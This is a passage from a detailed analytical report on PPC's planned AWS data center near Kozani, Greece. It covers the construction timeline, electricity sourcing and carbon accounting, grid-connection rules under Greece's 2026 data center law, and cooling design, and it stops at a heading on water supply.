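Between August and November, the planned start slipped by at least half a year while the finish date stayed the same, so PPC has in effect shortened the construction period. Building from the beginning of July 2027 to the end of December 2028 would take 18 months, while the environmental study allows about 24. OT mentions both figures as if they were consistent, but 24 months from July 2027 would end in mid-2029. To use the full 24 months and still finish in 2028, PPC would have to start around New Year 2027, but Newmoney reported that it doesn't expect the final agreement with AWS until the first quarter.

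PPC could narrow the gap in several ways. Under the study, it can put up the four buildings in stages, so it could hand over the first in late 2028 and the others during 2029. It could also prepare the ground before the main works begin. Much of the power equipment would come in prefabricated containers, which factories can assemble and test while builders are still pouring foundations. The 24 months may already include this last saving, since the study also assumes modular construction.

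Equipment supply may constrain the schedule more than the building work does. PPC has consulted manufacturers at least three times in 2026: in February on power and cooling equipment, in the spring on "Critical Powering Equipment", and from 25 June to 10 July on generators and transformer modules. In the June document, PPC warned that these items could determine the schedule for the whole project, citing the long delivery times revealed by earlier responses.

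It is unclear how much of the power equipment PPC has already secured. OT lists generators and transformers among the €100 million of tenders that PPC was due to complete in June. Yet at the end of June PPC was still asking for indicative prices for generators, and it described buying them as a strategic decision it might or might not take. The tenders may have covered only part of what the site needs, because 144 generators of 3 MVA would probably cost more than €100 million alone.

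Buyers of large diesel generators have recently had to wait well over a year for delivery. If PPC orders in April 2027 and the wait is 18 months, the generators will arrive in October 2028. That leaves about two months to install, connect and test 144 machines, which is very little time. Ordering earlier would help, but PPC might have to do so before AWS had signed the lease.

Even if the buildings are handed over on time, AWS would still have to install its servers and network before the site could operate, which usually takes months in a building of this size. The first building could plausibly be ready at the end of 2028 if PPC signs on time and equipment arrives early. Completing all four by then would require PPC to finish about six months sooner than the study estimates, so mid-2029 is a more realistic date for the complete first phase. The last servers would start up some time after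 that.

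## Where the electricity would come from

With every server running, the site would use about 2.33 TWh a year, an average of about 266 MW, day and night. AWS plans to cover at least part of this with renewable electricity from PPC. Before the deal, Euro2day expected a ten-year power purchase agreement with PPC's adjacent solar farms. Solar farms produce nothing for about half the hours of the year, so other plants would have to power the servers much of the time.

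### What AWS would buy and what would reach the site

Under a renewable PPA, the buyer pays for a wind or solar farm's output but doesn't usually receive that electricity directly. The farm feeds the grid, and the buyer draws from the same grid, which carries power from whatever plants are running at that moment. Amazon's earlier contracts for Greek wind farms work this way; To Vima reported that the farms would feed their output directly into the main grid. In the European Union, a renewable plant can obtain a certificate, called a guarantee of origin, for each megawatt-hour it generates. A company that buys the certificate can count that megawatt-hour as renewable in its carbon accounts.

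Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports that PPC would be the site's electricity supplier as well as the seller of the renewable power, so PPC would also have to supply the data center when the farm is idle. On a windless night, it could run its own hydroelectric or gas plants or buy electricity on the wholesale market.

The type of power purchase agreement determines who bears the cost of covering nights when the farms generate too little. Under a pay-as-produced contract, AWS would buy whatever the farms generated and buy the rest separately, probably at a market-linked price. Under a baseload contract, PPC would promise a constant supply at an agreed price and lose money whenever filling the gaps cost more than expected. The companies haven't disclosed which type they are negotiating.

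### Annual and hourly matching

Most companies that describe their electricity as 100% renewable use annual matching. They add up a year's consumption and buy the same amount of renewable output, no matter when the plants generated it. Hourly matching is stricter because it counts renewable electricity only up to the amount the buyer uses in the same hour, so a surplus at noon can't make up for a shortfall at midnight.

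The expected output of PPC's Phoebe solar farm, near the site, works out at 1,600 MWh a year for each megawatt of capacity. Proto Thema's figures for a 940 MW solar complex nearby at Amyntaio, which PPC is developing with the German company RWE, give almost the same ratio. At that rate, PPC would need about 1,455 MW of solar panels to generate the site's 2.33 TWh a year, more than two and a half times Phoebe's capacity.

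On an average day, these panels would generate about 6,380 MWh, the same amount the site would use. The table is based on 12 hours of daylight, with output rising smoothly to a peak of about 835 MW at noon and then falling.

| Part of the day | Solar output (MWh) | Site's use (MWh) | Difference (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, 12 hours | 0 | 3,190 | −3,190 |
| Early morning and late afternoon, 2.5 hours | 330 | 660 | −330 |
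| Middle of the day, 9.5 hours | 6,050 | 2,530 | +3,520 |
| Whole day | 6,380 | 6,380 | 0 |

Annual matching gives 100%, but hourly matching gives only 45% because the site could use just 2,860 MWh of the solar output as it arrived. Over a year, about 1.3 TWh would arrive when the site couldn't use it. The real result would probably be somewhat worse, since surplus power in June can't supply the site during a dark week in December. Adding wind farms would raise the hourly score, because wind also blows at night and tends to be stronger in winter.

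PPC's announcement mentions Amazon's 2040 net-zero goal but doesn't specify either kind of matching. Amazon has reported matching all its electricity use with renewables since 2023, measured annually across its worldwide operations. By that method, AWS could describe the Kozani site as fully renewable even if gas plants supplied it on most nights.

A reasonable argument for the annual method is that a new solar farm can cut more emissions on a coal-heavy grid than on a cleaner one near the buyer, and a strict hourly rule may discourage companies from building on the coal-heavy grid. Google, by contrast, aims to run on carbon-free electricity in every hour by 2030. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes the most widely used rules for corporate carbon accounts, proposed moving to hourly matching. If that rule applied to Kozani, a solar-only PPA of this size would leave more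 than half of the site's consumption unmatched.

### PPC's wind, solar and hydroelectric plants

PPC had 7.6 GW of renewable capacity at the end of September 2026, and its renewable plants generated 8.3 TWh in the first nine months of the year. At full load, the data center would have used about 1.7 TWh in the same period, or a fifth of that output. However, PPC already sells this electricity to other customers, and some of the plants are outside Greece.

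The 2026 output was also unusually high. It rose by 3.2 TWh from a year earlier, while output from PPC's large hydroelectric plants rose by 102%, according to Madata.gr. Naftemporiki's *PPC strong 9 month results* reported that those plants' output had fallen by 0.4 TWh, or 15%, the year before, which implies that they generated about 2.3 TWh in the first nine months of 2025. Doubling that would add roughly 2.3 TWh, so about 70% of the 2026 increase came from fuller rivers and reservoirs rather than new wind and solar farms, and a dry year could reverse that gain.

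New solar farms better indicate what PPC could offer AWS. In 2025, PPC planned 2,130 MW of solar at the former mines. This would generate about 3.4 TWh a year, almost one and a half times the data center's needs, though PPC would share some of it with RWE. By May 2026, PPC was developing more than 3,000 MW of renewables in Western Macedonia, according to Ta Nea. PPC has also agreed to buy the remaining 51% of companies developing 1,175 MW of solar projects in Greece, as ered.gr (2026) reports. Greece's new data center law requires new plants to cover at least 60% of the data center's annual consumption.

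### The study's comparison with 6.3 GW of wind and solar

The environmental study presents the site as a small load for the region. According to Newmoney, the study counts about 2.9 GW of wind and solar plants in operation and another 3.4 GW with final grid connection offers. The site's 300 MW is about 5% of the 6.3 GW total. The study concludes that the site shouldn't put disproportionate pressure on the national system or congest the region's power lines.

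The arithmetic is right, but it compares a nearly constant load with the maximum output of wind and solar plants, which they seldom reach. Measured by energy, the site's share is three to five times as large. If all 6.3 GW were solar, it would generate about 10.1 TWh a year, and the site would use 23% of that. If it were all wind, at a typical Greek output of about 2,300 MWh per megawatt a year, it would generate 14.5 TWh, and the site would use 16%. The actual share lies between these two figures.

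The share rises to between 35% and 50% when only plants already in operation are counted. Developers may never build some of the remaining 3.4 GW, and other customers have already contracted for part of the existing output. The study's estimate that the site would account for 4–5% of Greece's annual demand is a fairer comparison. The site could still put little strain on the local power lines, since the old power station sent out far more than 300 MW through the same substation. But the 5% figure is little help in judging whether the region's wind and solar plants could supply the site.

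### Batteries and pumped storage

Storage could move some of the midday surplus into the night. PPC plans 860 MW of storage in Western Macedonia, in batteries and two pumped-storage projects at the former Kardia and South Field mines. A pumped-storage plant uses spare electricity to pump water uphill and recovers most of that energy later by letting the water run down through turbines. PPC said in a June 2026 statement on the region that both pumped-storage projects were under development.

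The 860 MW figure measures how fast the storage could deliver electricity, but not for how long. If all of it could run at full power for four hours, it would hold 3,440 MWh, nearly enough to cover the average daily shortfall in the table. PPC would also need roughly a seventh more solar output, because this kind of storage typically loses about 20% of the electricity put into it.

PPC's battery at Amyntaio, where construction began in 2025, can deliver 50 MW for four hours, or 200 MWh. That is less than a fifth of the data center's average load, and the stored energy equals about 45 minutes of the site's consumption. PPC added other storage projects in Greece in the first nine months of 2026, according to its results, as reported by iefimerida.gr, but most of the 860 MW of storage planned for the region is still unbuilt. Even the full 860 MW wouldn't cover the shortfall in a cloudy winter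 week, when there is little surplus electricity to store.

### The gas conversion of Ptolemaida 5

PPC is relying on gas for those weeks, and its main project is converting Ptolemaida 5, the country's last lignite unit, to gas. On 24 March 2026, PPC signed a construction contract with the builder Terna, worth about €400–420 million according to Insider.gr. The environment ministry approved the change of fuel on 18 May.

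Terna would first install a 295 MW gas turbine, due at the end of 2027. This is an open-cycle plant, which lets its hot exhaust escape. By the end of 2029, Terna would add a boiler and a steam turbine to use that heat, making it a 439 MW combined-cycle plant. Net efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that leaves the plant as electricity, would rise from 39.5% to 58.4%, according to iEnergeia.gr.

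The timetable for the conversion is tight. DESFA, the gas network operator, still has to build an 11.55-kilometre pipeline to the plant, which should take about a year. Keeping the unit in reserve on lignite until March 2027 also leaves less time for the work, though PPC hasn't changed its target for the first phase. A delay of a few months wouldn't leave the data center without power, because the data center isn't due until the end of 2028 and PPC has 2.7 GW of capacity at four other gas-fired power stations.

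PPC's public descriptions of the gas unit are hard to reconcile. Ta Nea describes gas as complementary to renewables, yet both Ta Nea and OT report that the converted unit would mainly serve the data center. The unit's new environmental terms provide for 1,800 GWh a year in the first phase and 2,700 GWh in the second. The second figure is more than the site's entire consumption, and to reach it the unit would have to run at over 70% of full output, far more than a plant kept only for emergencies would.

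These figures are what the plant is allowed to produce, and actual output could be much lower. The same terms allow 4,620 GWh a year from lignite, but the unit's low use in 2025 implies that it generated only about 1,000 GWh that year. How often PPC runs the gas unit will depend on fuel prices and how much storage it has built.

PPC has also planned a 100 MW gas unit at Agios Dimitrios to support the data center, and To Vima still listed the unit in May 2026. The new pipeline's design would allow a later extension to Agios Dimitrios, so PPC could generate electricity from gas at the site.

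### Supply behind the meter and from the grid

In April 2025, Stassis said the site would get power directly from generating plants, not from the grid. By August 2026, PPC described this behind-the-meter supply as a possibility, with the grid as backup, according to InfoCom. The environmental study from November describes cables from IPTO's 400 kV substation. Unless PPC adds private lines or builds plants on the site, the data center will draw most of its electricity through the public grid, like other large customers.

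A private connection can reduce network charges and the load on public power lines, but the data center's demand can still affect the wholesale market. If PPC diverted the output of an existing gas plant to the data center, other plants would have to replace that supply in the market. Other customers are protected from this effect only if PPC builds plants that it wouldn't have built otherwise.

### Carbon emissions

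Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat. At the efficiencies planned for Ptolemaida 5, this comes to about 0.51 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity in the first phase and 0.35 in the second. PPC's whole fleet averaged 0.36 in the first nine months of 2026, down from 0.47 a year earlier, according to OT. These figures give the following estimates for the site at full load:

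| Source of the 2.33 TWh | CO₂ per year (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Solar as it arrives, combined-cycle gas for the rest | 0.44 |
| Solar as it arrives, open-cycle gas for the rest | 0.66 |
| Combined-cycle gas only | 0.80 |
| PPC's average mix in 2026 | 0.84 |

The table excludes methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines, which would add to the climate effect. It also excludes any credit for the surplus electricity that the solar farms would export at midday.

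That credit is the main emissions argument for the deal. In the example, the farms would send about 1.3 TWh a year to other customers. If every megawatt-hour replaced one from a gas plant as efficient as the one running at night, the site would add almost nothing to total emissions. The argument fails if the surplus arrives when Greece already has more solar power than it can use, or if PPC would have built the same farms without AWS. The second is plausible for at least some of the farms, since PPC announced its solar programme long before it had a tenant.

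Gas is much cleaner than lignite, which releases at least 1.15 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour in Greek plants, but the total reduction in emissions depends on how much the new unit runs. Ptolemaida 5 generated about 1 TWh in 2025, which would have emitted roughly 1.15 million tonnes. At 2.7 TWh a year, the combined-cycle plant would emit about 0.93 million tonnes, only a fifth less. PPC had decided to abandon lignite anyway, so the closure can't be attributed to the data center.

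### Whether the site would use solar power that now goes to waste

Greek grid operators already have to order wind and solar plants to reduce their output at times, a practice called curtailment. Curtailment totaled about 0.9 TWh in 2024 and considerably more in 2025, mostly around midday in spring, when the sun is strong and few people need heating or air conditioning.

A data center in a region full of solar farms would use fairly little of this curtailed power. If curtailment occurred in 1,000 hours of the year, a constant load of 266 MW could absorb at most 0.27 TWh, or about 11% of the site's annual consumption. During the rest of the year, it would need electricity that others could have used.

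The new solar farms that PPC would build to match the site's consumption could make curtailment worse. On a bright spring day, 1,455 MW of panels might generate 1,200 MW at noon. The data center would use 266 MW, leaving more than 900 MW for a market that already had too much power. Meeting only the 60% rule would take about 870 MW of solar and still leave a midday surplus of about 450 MW. PPC can avoid this by using more wind or having enough storage ready when the farms open.

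### Wholesale prices and household bills

Stassis said at an industry conference in Helsinki in June 2026 that the data center would not affect household or business electricity bills. According to the Greek broadcaster Skai, he argued that a very large customer gets the best price when demand suddenly rises, so new generating capacity is needed to protect other customers. PPC would build that capacity in Western Macedonia along with the data center.

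Stassis was more cautious earlier. In October 2025 he said that data centers could raise consumer prices if badly managed, according to InfoCom. Newsit later reported his view that adding a large data center load would increase the average cost of energy. His June promise is consistent with these remarks only if PPC adds enough new supply. On the day he made that promise, he signed an agreement with a Google executive to study how data centers affect grids and electricity prices.

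A new load can raise the wholesale price for all buyers, because the most expensive plant needed to meet demand in each hour generally sets the price paid to every plant. An extra 266 MW makes little difference on a sunny afternoon, when cheap solar power is plentiful, but on a winter evening it may require another gas plant, which raises the price across the whole market.

New gas capacity helps prevent shortages but doesn't guarantee cheap power. iEnergeia.gr considers lignite competitive again when gas reaches €60 per megawatt-hour. At that price, fuel alone would cost more than €150 per megawatt-hour of electricity in the open-cycle plant and more than €100 in the combined-cycle one. Both figures are above the average wholesale price of around €90 that PPC gave in June. The risk to bills is therefore highest between the data center's opening and the end of 2029, when the converted unit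 is due to become more efficient.

Evidence from the United States is mixed. Newsit cites wholesale price increases of up to 267% in areas with many data centers. That figure matches a 2025 Bloomberg analysis that compared prices with those five years earlier. The pandemic had pushed the earlier prices down, so data centers explain only part of the rise. Stronger evidence comes from PJM, the largest American grid region, which holds auctions to pay power plants for being available. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to existing and expected data centers. Demand there had grown faster than companies could build power plants.

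Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, however, found that American states with faster growth in electricity demand tended to have smaller retail price increases between 2019 and 2024, because utilities could spread the fixed costs of their networks over more sales. Greece could benefit in the same way if the data center pays its full share of network costs and the new plants open on time. Its experience would be closer to PJM's if several large data centers opened before the new plants.

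For a single 300 MW site, the effect on an ordinary household would probably be small. Greece uses roughly 50 TWh of electricity a year, so an increase of €1 per megawatt-hour in the average wholesale price would cost consumers about €50 million if suppliers passed it on in full. A household using 4 MWh a year would pay €4 more. Stassis's claim of no effect is too strong, because the site would need power on winter evenings when its solar farms produce none. But the claim would be hard to disprove from bills, because larger swings in wholesale prices would easily hide a change of one or two euros per megawatt-hour. Wholesale prices rose sharply in 2026 after war broke out in Iran, and Stassis expects them to start 2027 high and then ease, Newmoney reports.

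## The grid connection and Greece's 2026 data center law

Most of the data center's electricity would reach it through the high-voltage grid, whichever plants generate it. Only IPTO can grant connections of this size, and in November 2026 the Greek Parliament changed the rules for granting them.

### The substation at the old power station

The closed Agios Dimitrios power station gives PPC an existing grid connection. Its units fed electricity into a neighbouring IPTO substation at 400 kV, the highest voltage on the Greek grid, and the substation once took in more than 1,550 MW. High-voltage lines work equally well in both directions, so the lines that carried electricity away from the station can also bring it in. The data center's first phase would need less than a fifth of the power the substation used to handle. At another site, PPC might have needed a long new 400 kV line, which European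 grid companies often take ten years or more to plan, permit and build.

The high voltage also keeps the cables to a manageable size, because it delivers the same power with less current. Delivering 300 MW takes about 430 amperes at 400 kV, but about 5,250 at 33 kV. One underground 400 kV circuit can typically carry at least 1,000 amperes, which is more than the whole site needs.

PPC plans to run underground cables from the substation to its own transformers. Press reports differ on whether there would be two cables or four. Two would be enough for the first phase because each transformer could have its own, and the site could keep running if one failed. Four would provide more backup or leave room for later buildings.

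The 1,550 MW figure doesn't prove that IPTO can deliver the same amount to a customer. The old station produced power at the substation, whereas a data center needs other plants to send power there. IPTO has to check that they could do so on a winter evening, when the region's solar farms are idle, with one line out of service. The lignite units that helped keep the local voltage steady are also gone. At midday, the data center would make IPTO's job easier by using solar power that the lines would otherwise have to carry out of the region.

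### Waiting for IPTO's terms

IPTO sets its terms in a connection offer, which specifies where a customer can connect, what has to be built and what it will cost. PPC had applied by August. According to Madata.gr, in mid-November PPC was waiting for the new law to take full effect and expected IPTO's terms within weeks of that, which would mean before the end of 2026. PPC had not announced an offer by early December.

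An earlier offer would not have helped PPC much, because the October draft of the law also covered projects already in the queue. According to InfoCom, a developer still waiting for an offer would have twelve months from the law's publication to complete its paperwork, while one with an offer but no signed connection contract would have five months.

Even after receiving an offer, PPC would still have to accept it within two months, sign a connection contract and build the connection.

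### The queue that led to the law

At the end of 2025, IPTO had requests to connect data centers with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. Within months the total had passed 4.5 GW, according to *ΑΔΜΗΕ* (2026), a report on the engineering site Michanikos.gr that cites people familiar with the requests. By September it was about 5 GW. The environmental study puts PPC's 300 MW at about 3% of Greece's peak demand, so 5 GW is roughly half of that peak.

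Developers favoured Attica, the region around Athens, until its grid filled up, and then made requests elsewhere in the country. Michanikos.gr lists Western Macedonia first among the areas that now attract strong interest, so PPC may not be the only company that wants capacity near its old power stations.

Nikos Tsafos, the deputy minister for environment and energy, said in September that the grid could not take all these data centers. Madata.gr reports that he also ruled out the method Greece had used for wind and solar farms, which ranked projects by filing date. That method rewards developers for applying early, even if they have no customer, permit or money, and their unbuilt projects can block better ones. Tsafos wanted to favor projects with a realistic chance of being built.

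The ministry published a draft on 10 October, as part of a wider bill on the electricity market, and gave the public two weeks to comment. To Pontiki reports that the ministry submitted the bill to Parliament on 31 October. A committee approved it in principle on 5 November, and the full Parliament passed it on 11 November, 32 days after the draft appeared.

### The rules applied to 300 MW

InfoCom, Newmoney and iEnergeia.gr described the October draft in detail. The best check on which provisions passed is the summary Stassis gave analysts five days after the vote, which OT published. It covers the main obligations but omits several of the draft's more detailed rules, which may have changed before the vote.

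| Rule | Reported terms | For 300 MW | In Stassis's summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | €200,000 per MW | €60 million | Yes |
| Turnover test | More than 30% of a notional €10 million per MW | More than €900 million | No |
| Fee for extending an offer | €2,000 per MW per month | €600,000 per month | No |
| Renewable supply | At least 60% of annual consumption | About 1.4 TWh at full load | Yes, from new plants |
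| Priority above 200 MW | Dispatchable generation or storage for 80% of maximum demand | 240 MW | Priority only, without the conditions |
| Annual local payment | €20,000 per MW | €6 million | Yes, without an amount |

The guarantee is a bank's promise to pay if the developer fails to deliver. PPC would pay the bank a fee rather than hand over €60 million in cash. Under the draft, the guarantee must run for at least three years and stay in force until the whole site has power. It falls by a quarter, to €45 million, once PPC signs the connection contract, and falls further as parts of the site come into operation. PPC would lose the guarantee if it failed to renew it on time, missed the deadline for connecting the site or cancelled after IPTO made a final offer.

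That last condition creates a risk for PPC, which expects IPTO's offer before the end of 2026 but the final agreement with AWS only in the first quarter of 2027. If AWS withdrew in between and PPC then cancelled its request, PPC could lose the €60 million. It could instead keep the offer and look for another tenant. The companies haven't disclosed whether AWS shares this risk under the memorandum.

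The turnover test is hardly an obstacle for PPC. A developer must show annual revenue above 30% of the notional construction cost in at least one of the last three years, and it can count the revenue of its shareholders and related companies. PPC took in €7.27 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about eight times the €900 million threshold.

Smaller developers would find the test much harder. The Greek group Karatzis has proposed a 430 MW data center at Orchomenos, in central Greece, for about €240 million, according to bankingnews.gr's *Data Centers* (2026). Under the law's formula, the project's notional cost would be €4.3 billion, so the group and its related companies would need about €1.3 billion in revenue. The guarantee would be €86 million, more than a third of the stated investment. The regional authorities also rejected the project's environmental study because the site is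 on highly productive farmland. PPC's plot avoids that objection because it is a former lignite yard.

### Permits and the life of an offer

Under the draft, an application must include a full environmental study, preliminary approval of the building permit, proof of the developer's right to use the land and a detailed construction schedule. PPC already has the land, the study and the preliminary approval. The schedule may need more work, since PPC's public target leaves less time for construction than the study does.

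A connection offer lasts three years. If IPTO issued one to PPC in December 2026, it would run until December 2029, about half a year after PPC could realistically finish all four buildings. PPC could extend the offer once, for up to two years, at a total cost of up to €14.4 million. If it still hadn't finished by then, it would lose the reserved capacity, the fees and the guarantee. These terms are fairly generous to a developer that plans to build, and mainly hurt companies that reserve capacity hoping to sell the project later.

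iEnergeia.gr adds that some changes would count as a new application: a different applicant, an increase in capacity of more than 10%, or a move to a plot that doesn't touch the original one. PPC could therefore raise the site's maximum demand to 330 MW under the same application, but a connection for 1 GW would need a new one. The rule on applicants could also catch PPC if it later moved the data center into a separate company, as businesses often do to borrow against a single project. It would be safer to choose the company before IPTO makes its offer.

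The draft treats buildings that work as one installation as a single project, so PPC can't divide the site to get around the rules. IPTO would consider whether the plots adjoin, whether the owners are linked and how far apart the applications were submitted. PPC's four buildings clearly form one site. Together they exceed the 200 MW threshold for priority, which none of them would reach separately.

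Within twelve months of the offer, and before signing the connection contract, PPC would also have to submit a power purchase agreement (PPA) and a technical report on the site's efficiency and cooling. Missing or incomplete documents would cancel the offer. The planned PPAs with AWS are the obvious way to meet the first requirement, so the connection contract depends partly on the two companies' talks. If those talks continue beyond the first quarter of 2027, the connection contract could also be delayed.

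### Who pays for the grid

Data centers have to pay the full cost of their own connection and a share of the cost of the existing or new grid equipment behind it. If IPTO extends or reinforces the grid for just one data center, that data center's developer pays for all of it. IPTO can't add the cost to its regulated asset base, the pool of investments it recovers, with a return, through network charges on everyone's bills. After the work is finished, IPTO compares the actual cost with what the developer paid and charges or refunds the difference.

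This protects households well when a cable serves a single data center. The protection is less clear when IPTO reinforces a line that also benefits solar farms or a nearby town, because someone has to decide how much of the cost the data center caused. The grid operators have to propose a method for calculating the charges, and the energy regulator, RAAEY, has to approve it. The cost at Agios Dimitrios may be modest because the substation is next door, but neither PPC nor IPTO has published an estimate.

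### Full and partly full substations

Every two months, IPTO would assess how much more data center demand each of its extra-high-voltage substations could take, and RAAEY would publish the results. A full substation might accept no more data centers, in which case IPTO could refuse to offer a connection, propose another substation or require the developer to build a new one. A substation would count as partly full if less than half of its estimated capacity for serving customers was free, and a developer connecting there would have to build a new substation. A data center could use the existing equipment only where at least half was free.

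IPTO's classification of Agios Dimitrios could affect PPC's schedule more than the guarantee does. If PPC took 300 MW and there were no other large customers, the substation would need an estimated capacity of at least 600 MW for half to remain free. The old station's output suggests that the substation could pass, but IPTO's estimate will depend on the surrounding grid and the capacity already promised to others. If PPC had to build another 400 kV substation, it would face extra costs and perhaps a later opening. The transformers it already plans might meet part of the requirement, though this is unclear from accounts of the draft.

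The wider bill also introduced flexible connections for areas where the grid is short of capacity. According to iEnergeia.gr, a customer could connect sooner by letting the grid operator limit its supply, within agreed bounds and without compensation. AWS could probably accept such limits more easily for AI training than for cloud services. PPC has not said it wants a flexible connection.

### The 60% rule

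Developers can meet the renewable supply rule through direct lines to renewable plants, their own generation or PPAs, including purely financial ones. Tsafos said in September that the ministry was considering a requirement to match the timing of generation and consumption, but thought it would be hard to apply. The draft requires only annual matching.

Stassis said that the 60% must come from new renewable generation, while InfoCom, Newmoney and iEnergeia.gr described the draft as requiring renewable generation, without specifying that it be new. If Stassis is right, PPC can't meet the rule by assigning AWS the output of dams and wind farms that have run for years. His version is probably closer to the final law, since he spoke after the vote and the stricter reading would require more of PPC. Whether PPC's recently finished solar farms qualify will depend on how the law defines "new".

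The ministry's summary of the October draft, published by Reporter.gr, gives only the 60% minimum. Its summary of the bill it later sent to Parliament, published by Proto Thema, adds that a ministerial decision will specify how much of a data center's demand renewable plants and storage must cover. The minister could use that decision to make the rule considerably tougher, for example by requiring batteries as well as solar farms. PPC and AWS may have to agree a price for their PPAs before they know what the decision contains.

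### The annual payment

The law also introduced an annual payment to the area around each data center. The three detailed accounts of the October draft don't mention it, so the government probably added it after the consultation. In early November, HuffPost Greece (2026) reported €15,000 per megawatt a year for municipalities and local consumers. On 23 November, bankingnews.gr reported €20,000, with 75% going to municipalities and 25% to households in the area.

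The government may have raised the payment during the debate in Parliament, or HuffPost Greece may have reported only the municipalities' share, since 75% of €20,000 is €15,000. The €20,000 figure is the better one to use because it dates from after the vote. At that rate, municipalities around Agios Dimitrios would receive €4.5 million a year and households €1.5 million. Together that is about €2.60 for each megawatt-hour the site would use at full load, a small addition to its electricity costs.

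### Priority for sites above 200 MW

Under the October draft, IPTO would examine requests from data centers above 200 MW before all other data center requests if the developer accepted extra obligations. The developer would have to declare that dispatchable generation, storage or both will cover at least 80% of the site's maximum demand. Dispatchable plants, such as gas and large hydroelectric plants, can raise their output when the grid operator asks. The data centers would not get priority over factories, hospitals or any other type of customer.

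For PPC, 80% is 240 MW. Storage would have to hold at least six hours of the site's maximum demand, or 1,800 MWh, nine times the capacity of PPC's battery at Amyntaio. The plants or batteries must start operating after 1 January 2027 and no later than the data center. PPC's planned 295 MW gas turbine at Ptolemaida 5 is large enough and due in time, but the law would have to allow the conversion of an existing station.

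Developers with priority can also submit the full file for their environmental studies by the deadline for accepting an offer instead of with the application, so they have more time to prepare it. PPC no longer needs much extra time, because its study is already out for consultation.

The 80% condition has a sound technical basis, because a 300 MW data center with 240 MW of controllable supply is much less likely to cause a shortage on a winter evening than one with none. The size threshold is harder to justify on these grounds, since a 100 MW data center with 80 MW of batteries would help in the same way but gets no priority. The priority also depends on a declaration about plants that may not exist for years, and the accounts of the draft mention no specific penalty for a developer whose plant is late.

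### Whether the rule was written for PPC

Newmoney wrote in October that the priority rule "photographs" the PPC–AWS plan, a Greek expression meaning that the provision was drafted to fit one beneficiary. The rule does fit the plan closely, since the project is above 200 MW and PPC already had suitable plants under development. The draft also appeared 23 days after the memorandum. The state owns a third of PPC, so the government has a financial interest in the project's success.

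Tsafos had announced a law on data centers before PPC announced the deal, which weakens the timing as evidence that the ministry designed the rule for PPC. The Orchomenos project is also above 200 MW, so PPC isn't the only developer that could apply. But the Karatzis group would need 344 MW of dispatchable plant or storage, which is much harder for a company that isn't a power producer. The rule therefore seems to strongly favour PPC, but without the ministry's internal documents it is harder to show whether that was the purpose.

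Dnews' *Data centers* makes the broader case against the rule, which was paragraph 8 of article 22 in the draft. It argues that priority can be a large commercial advantage because grid capacity is scarce, and that the conditions suit big energy groups better than independent developers. Dnews contrasts the rule with the Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed by the European Commission in June 2026, which could give a project special status for its energy sustainability, innovation or contribution to a stable grid. It also cautions that nobody has confirmed the PPC project meets all the extra conditions.

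Dnews also raises EU Directive 2019/944, which requires access to electricity grids without discrimination. Greece could still treat developers unequally, but only for an objective reason and in a proportionate way. The 200 MW threshold seems the easiest part to challenge. A smaller developer that lost capacity at a particular substation to PPC would have a stronger complaint than one that only waited longer for an answer. Stassis's summary confirms that the law allows priority above 200 MW, but not whether Parliament kept the 80% and six-hour conditions, without which the rule would be much harder to defend.

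### The opposition, the government and PPC

All the opposition parties expressed concern about data centers while the bill was in committee, according to iEnergeia.gr. PASOK, a centre-left party, accepted that Greece needed rules but objected to leaving the terms to private agreements. Its spokesman on the bill, Frangiskos Parasyris, cited the Amazon–PPC memorandum and said nobody knew what the local community would get from it, as iefimerida.gr's *Mε τις ψήφους της ΝΔ εγκρίθηκε το ν/σ για τη βελτίωση* reports. The annual payment partly addresses his concern, since it applies whatever PPC and AWS agree.

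PASOK also proposed an amendment that would set minimum distances from homes, limit noise and local heating, and end special building privileges for data centers. iefimerida.gr's *Tροπολογίες του ΠΑΣΟΚ για τη μετάπτωση από τα πράσινα στα μπλε τιμολόγια* describes the party's concern that developers would build too many data centers in the same places. These are mostly planning questions, which the connection rules hardly address.

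Greek Solution, a right-wing nationalist party, focused on electricity bills. Its speaker, Konstantinos Boubas, wanted the law to make data centers pay for every grid project planned to accommodate them. The draft already required this for works that serve only a data center, so the remaining disagreement was about shared works.

The most ambitious alternative came in March, months before the bill, from former prime minister Alexis Tsipras's institute. It accused the government of offering land, energy and water to American technology companies without asking for anything in return. in.gr's *Ινστιτούτο Αλέξη Τσίπρα* (2026) summarises its proposals, which include reserving 10–15% of each data center's computing capacity for universities, public services and start-ups. At Agios Dimitrios, that would be equivalent to 24–36 MW of the 240 MW of IT power. The new law does require something in return,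 through the 60% rule and the local payment, but the published accounts mention no reserved computing capacity. AWS would probably resist such a requirement, because it would have to give up servers it had paid for.

The government called its rules very strict. The environment and energy minister, Stavros Papastavrou, told the committee that Greece must not miss the industrial revolution that AI was bringing. The ministry argues that investors will pay for the grid works they need, and that only those with real money and mature plans will be able to reserve capacity. These are good reasons for the guarantee and the turnover test, but they don't explain why a well-financed 150 MW project should wait behind a 300 MW one.

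PPC welcomed the law. Stassis called it demanding but clear and fair, and said it favoured mature, well-funded projects backed by renewable energy, which he thought described Kozani. He has good reason to like the law, because its rules could remove many of PPC's competitors from the queue, while PPC only has to pay a bank fee and complete some paperwork.

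## Cooling water, waste heat and jobs around Kozani

Greece's new connection rules barely cover a data center's effects on its neighbours. The environmental permit covers them, and PPC's study for the permit gives figures for water, waste heat and jobs. Locally, the data center is mostly compared with the lignite industry.

### How the cooling would work

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. In the densest racks, pumps would push a liquid through metal plates mounted on the processors, where it absorbs heat. A heat exchanger then passes the heat to a separate loop of water, which carries it to large outdoor coolers, where fans blow outside air over the pipes. The cooled water then returns to the building. This liquid system would handle 60–90% of the heat.

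Air would remove the other 10–40%, mostly from ordinary servers and from parts without plates, such as memory and power supplies. OT reports that the air system consumes no water and that the liquid system consumes it only when the temperature is above 25°C. Below that, outside air alone can cool the loop, and the same water keeps circulating.

On hotter days the outside air is too warm to do this well. PPC's February design, as described by InfoCom, therefore used "adiabatic dry coolers" for the AI halls. These wet the incoming air, and evaporation cools it before it reaches the pipes. PPC has to replace the water that evaporates.

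The consultants estimate that the hybrid system saves about 133,000 cubic metres of water a year, which implies that the alternative would have used about 336,000.

### Water from the Polyfytos reservoir

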